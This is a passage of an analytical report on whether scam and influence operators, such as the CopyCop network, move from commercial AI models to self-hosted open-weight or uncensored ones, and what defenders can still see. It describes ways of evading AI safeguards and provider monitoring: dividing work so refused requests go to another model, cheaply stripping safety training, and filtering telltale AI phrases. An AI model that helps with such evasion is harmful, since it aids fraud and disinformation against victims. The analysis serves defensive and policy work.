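Other sources suggest other motives. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere* states that the server was meant to avoid foreign web-hosting companies that would block the operation, and does not mention bans by AI providers. Clint Watts of Microsoft told the Post that Dougan knew in-house production would make him harder to detect or restrict. Dougan himself complained about bias, which would have given him a reason to leave AI providers even if they had all tolerated him.

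Saving money on the model is an unlikely motive. If 300 sites each published an article every hour, with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per article, GPT-6 Luna would write the day's 7,200 articles for about four dollars. Commercial models cost more in 2024, but the network was also much smaller.

Dougan had several reasons to move to open-weight models, and trouble with Western services probably hastened the move. The expected cost of bans, which Musser's switching condition includes, may have led him to leave, but he also valued things the condition leaves out, such as political slant and secrecy.

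The new server didn't clearly bring a larger audience either. NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told the Post that the network's views had risen from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million by October. The October figure is a total since September 2023. If the May figure is too, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million a month afterwards, when an American presidential election was approaching.

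### Why scammers may not follow

According to the Treasury, the GRU helped pay for CopyCop's AI server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and at least 100 websites. Ukrainian intelligence also says a GRU unit paid for the network's servers and AI tools, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026).

In November 2026 hackers published data from Dougan's devices. Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* that the data confirm funding by the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank. This is compatible with the earlier accounts, because the GRU officer who paid Dougan worked under cover as the think tank's deputy director.

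A scam office has to make a profit without funding from an intelligence service. It also has less reason to want an uncensored model, because it mostly wants translations of affectionate messages. Dougan wanted articles with a pro-Russian slant, which a commercial model might soften or refuse.

But the hacked data do not suggest that Dougan was rich. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, describes him as receiving virtually no money for his propaganda and complaining of meagre earnings by 2026. A small model also doesn't need expensive equipment. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At four bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops. A model with 70 billion parameters would take up about 35 gigabytes.

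Somebody like Dougan, who has worked as an IT consultant, is probably the scarcer resource. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that Dougan developed his own program for spreading articles in bulk with AI. The leak includes a simulation of the program, though the person who supplied the data called the data incomplete.

Even well-funded organizations can fail to build a working system from an open-weight model. Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, commissioned a system based on Meta's Llama 2 to search news and social media for dissent. The project collapsed after a year and a half, according to Meduza's *The Russian ‘counterterrorism’ unit behind Alexei Navalny’s poisoning* (2026). A monitoring system is more ambitious than an article rewriter, but a scam office would also have to turn a downloaded model into a tool its staff could use every day.

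### Operators who combine models

Other operators have added models while continuing to use the ones they had. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting operators who appeared to use several models.

Stop News, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, came back to ChatGPT but now used other companies' tools for its videos. In the most elaborate cases, the operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian, split it into two-sentence pieces, and asked for a video prompt for each. They then had ChatGPT translate the script into French and apparently gave the prompts to another company's video model. OpenAI could match the finished TikTok videos to these prompts but could not tell which service had made them.

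Stop News resembles a low-skill business more closely than CopyCop does. It seems to be the work of a marketing company that also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed online gambling. A company like that presumably chooses its tools partly by price and convenience. After losing its accounts, this one returned to the same provider.

The same OpenAI report describes a group that used ChatGPT in Chinese to write phishing emails. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities. The group also researched a more automated system, based on DeepSeek, that would read web pages, compile a list of targets and write something likely to interest each of them. OpenAI could not confirm whether the group built this system or, if it did, which model it used.

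Even if the group used DeepSeek, it may not have hosted the model itself. Anybody can download DeepSeek's open-weight models, but the company also sells access to them. If the group bought that access, DeepSeek would have had the group's prompts and account records, though it might not have looked for phishing or passed anything on to OpenAI.

In these cases, operators seem to have divided their work between models rather than switched completely. An operator can use a commercial model for work that looks innocent, such as translation and editing, and another model for requests that the commercial one refuses. The commercial provider then never sees the requests that would have revealed the misuse.

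### Counting uncensored models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* is the broadest count of altered models. It searched Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, for words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated" and found 8,608 repositories (pages that offer models for download). In a test, 20 altered models complied with an average of 80.0 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 percent for unaltered models. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as others with 70 billion.

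Removing the safeguards is also cheap. The study cites a team that stripped most of them from a model with 70 billion parameters for less than 200 dollars. Most operators don't even need to do that, because they can download a version someone else has altered. More than half of the models in the study use a file format designed for consumer computers.

These figures show how easy it is to get an uncensored model, but not how many criminals use one. The search terms included "roleplay", so the count includes models people use for fiction and companionship. Downloads are also a poor measure of users. A person who rents a new cloud machine every week may download the same model fifty times a year, while an office of 300 people may download it once. Hugging Face does not publish downloads by user, and some repositories hide the total.

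Many low-skill operators also have little need for an uncensored model, because their requests look harmless. The study tested requests about topics such as fraud and election disinformation, which ordinary models often refuse, but almost any model would translate "I had a long day at the hospital." A scam office could therefore move from commercial providers to an ordinary open-weight model without appearing in any count of uncensored downloads.

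Services that sell AI to criminals do not have to run on uncensored models. One example is the Telegram romance-scam bot that advertised Claude. A service sold as a commercial model can also run on an open-weight one, as with the access reseller whose "GPT-5" answered like a small open-weight model. A service's name is therefore poor evidence of which model it runs on, and a customer may have moved to an open-weight model without knowing.

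### How far behind open-weight models are

In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones. That gap matters a lot for difficult research and complex software, but scam and spam operators seldom need the best model.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) offers some support for this. It covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and influence operations. The operators used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and only one case involved either of Anthropic's stronger model classes, Fable and Mythos. Price or restricted access may have kept operators away from the stronger models, so this does not prove that they had no use for them. But for a spammer, the relevant gap is between an open-weight model and the ordinary commercial model he already uses, which should be smaller than the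 gap between an open-weight model and the strongest commercial ones.

That gap also depends on the task.

| Task | Evidence that a modest open-weight model can do it | Where a commercial model probably still helps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting articles | CopyCop filled its sites with rewritten news | Correct formatting when nobody checks the output |
| Translation | CopyCop added sites in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, languages it had not used before | Rarer languages, and the right tone for a love letter |
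| Persona chat | A small model suggested replies for the gig workers on the fake dating apps | Remembering weeks of conversation without contradicting itself |

The evidence is strongest for article rewriting, where CopyCop's output is public and its mistakes are easy to see. For translation, the new sites show that the network could publish in Swahili, but not that a Swahili speaker would find the articles convincing. The evidence on persona chat is weaker still, because the small model on the dating apps may not have been open-weight and a worker chose among its suggestions.

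A small model on a cheap laptop is also a poor guide to what a larger open-weight model can do. An operator who rents a strong open-weight model from a hosting company may notice little difference from a commercial model in any of these tasks, except perhaps in rarer languages.

### Why many operators stay

Open-weight models have been good enough for much low-skill misuse for some time, yet operators still use commercial ones. In August 2026 OpenAI described Russian users who reached ChatGPT through VPNs and had it write comments for Substack, X, Facebook and other sites. They told it to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian. They used ChatGPT despite the inconvenience of a VPN and the risk that OpenAI would read their instructions.

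More effective operations have also used commercial models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports on two campaigns that used ChatGPT and that OpenAI rated 4 and 5 out of 6 for severity. They were the first campaigns the company had classed as high-impact.

Convenience probably explains much of this. A new worker can open a free ChatGPT account on a phone, and the same app translates messages, drafts rosters and answers questions about tax. If forty workers share a self-hosted model, somebody has to keep the server running, and everybody stops work when it fails. Dougan's script had a command for restarting his server. A ban is often a smaller inconvenience, because the operator can open or buy another account.

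Habit and mistrust matter too. The orders in some scam compounds to avoid Chinese models would rule out many of the best open-weight ones.

Providers' reports overstate the share of operators who stay on commercial models, because an operator who has moved entirely to a self-hosted model cannot appear in them. If half of all banned scammers had left for good, OpenAI would still find plenty of scammers on ChatGPT. The reports are good evidence that many operators still prefer commercial models, but they are not enough to determine what share do.

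### What hosting companies can check

An operator who leaves OpenAI or Anthropic usually still depends on other companies, and some of them can see as much of the operator's activity as the original provider did.

| Company | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model library, such as Hugging Face | Who uploads a model and how often people download it | Remove the model or require a login |
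| Company that runs open-weight models for customers | Account, payment, network address and, unless it has agreed not to look, the prompts | Filter requests, limit use or close the account |
| Cloud company that rents out machines | Account, payment, running time and amount of traffic, but normally not the prompts | Check identity, act on complaints or shut the machine down |
| Website host or domain registrar | The published pages, and sites that one customer opens in batches | Take the sites down and look for others like them |

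A company that runs open-weight models for its customers could search for groups of similar conversations, much like OpenAI, but it would have the same trouble telling a scam office from a translation agency. It may have less reason to try, since it did not make the model and competes largely on price.

Such companies seldom offer uncensored models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one among the 529 models available in October 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Anyone who wants an uncensored model therefore usually has to run it on a rented machine or at home. This hinders an operator who wants openly fraudulent text, but not one who wants translations, because an ordinary open-weight model can produce those.

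Model libraries could make uncensored models harder to find. The top 5 percent of uploaders account for more than 60 percent of downloads, so removing a few popular accounts would affect many users. Removal would not affect copies people already have, and it would also inconvenience the novelists and researchers who use these models. Requiring a login would have limited effect too, because third parties can upload copies that don't require one.

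A cloud company can check who rents a machine and respond to complaints about how it is used. It normally has no right to monitor what its customers' software does, and banks and hospitals would not rent machines from a company that did so. Dougan's AI server was in an apartment, so none of these checks would have applied to it.

His websites were easier to act against. The addresses of all 35 American sites were registered on a single day in January 2025, and the sites almost certainly ran on one server belonging to the American company Akamai. The network used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register groups of its French sites. These are the kinds of account-level signals that AI providers look for, and a web host could act on them without knowing which model wrote the articles.

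### What defenders lose

When an operator moves to a self-hosted model, the provider loses both the power to ban the operator and the account data that can link it to an attack. In the phishing case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI passed relevant indicators to other companies. A self-hosted model requires no registration, so OpenAI would have had no such link to find.

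Investigators can still learn from what an operator publishes. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked instructions and repeated wording in articles to reconstruct how an AI-driven campaign produced them, and also tries to identify the model. Recorded Future used CopyCop's stray replies in much the same way. This evidence depends on the operator's carelessness, and a simple program that searched each article for phrases such as "As an AI chatbot" would remove much of it.

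CopyCop remained visible after the move. Academics, journalists, a French government agency and several companies were already following it, and Dougan gave interviews. The most revealing material came from an intelligence service and from hackers. Few of these people or organizations would spend years investigating a ten-person scam office. Such an office also publishes far less, and its messages go to private, usually encrypted chats, where the recipients do not know that anything is wrong.

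If that office moved to a self-hosted model, the remaining evidence would be with the victims, their banks, and the dating sites and messaging companies through which the office contacted them. None of them would have the records of fines and debts that let OpenAI recognise the Poipet network.
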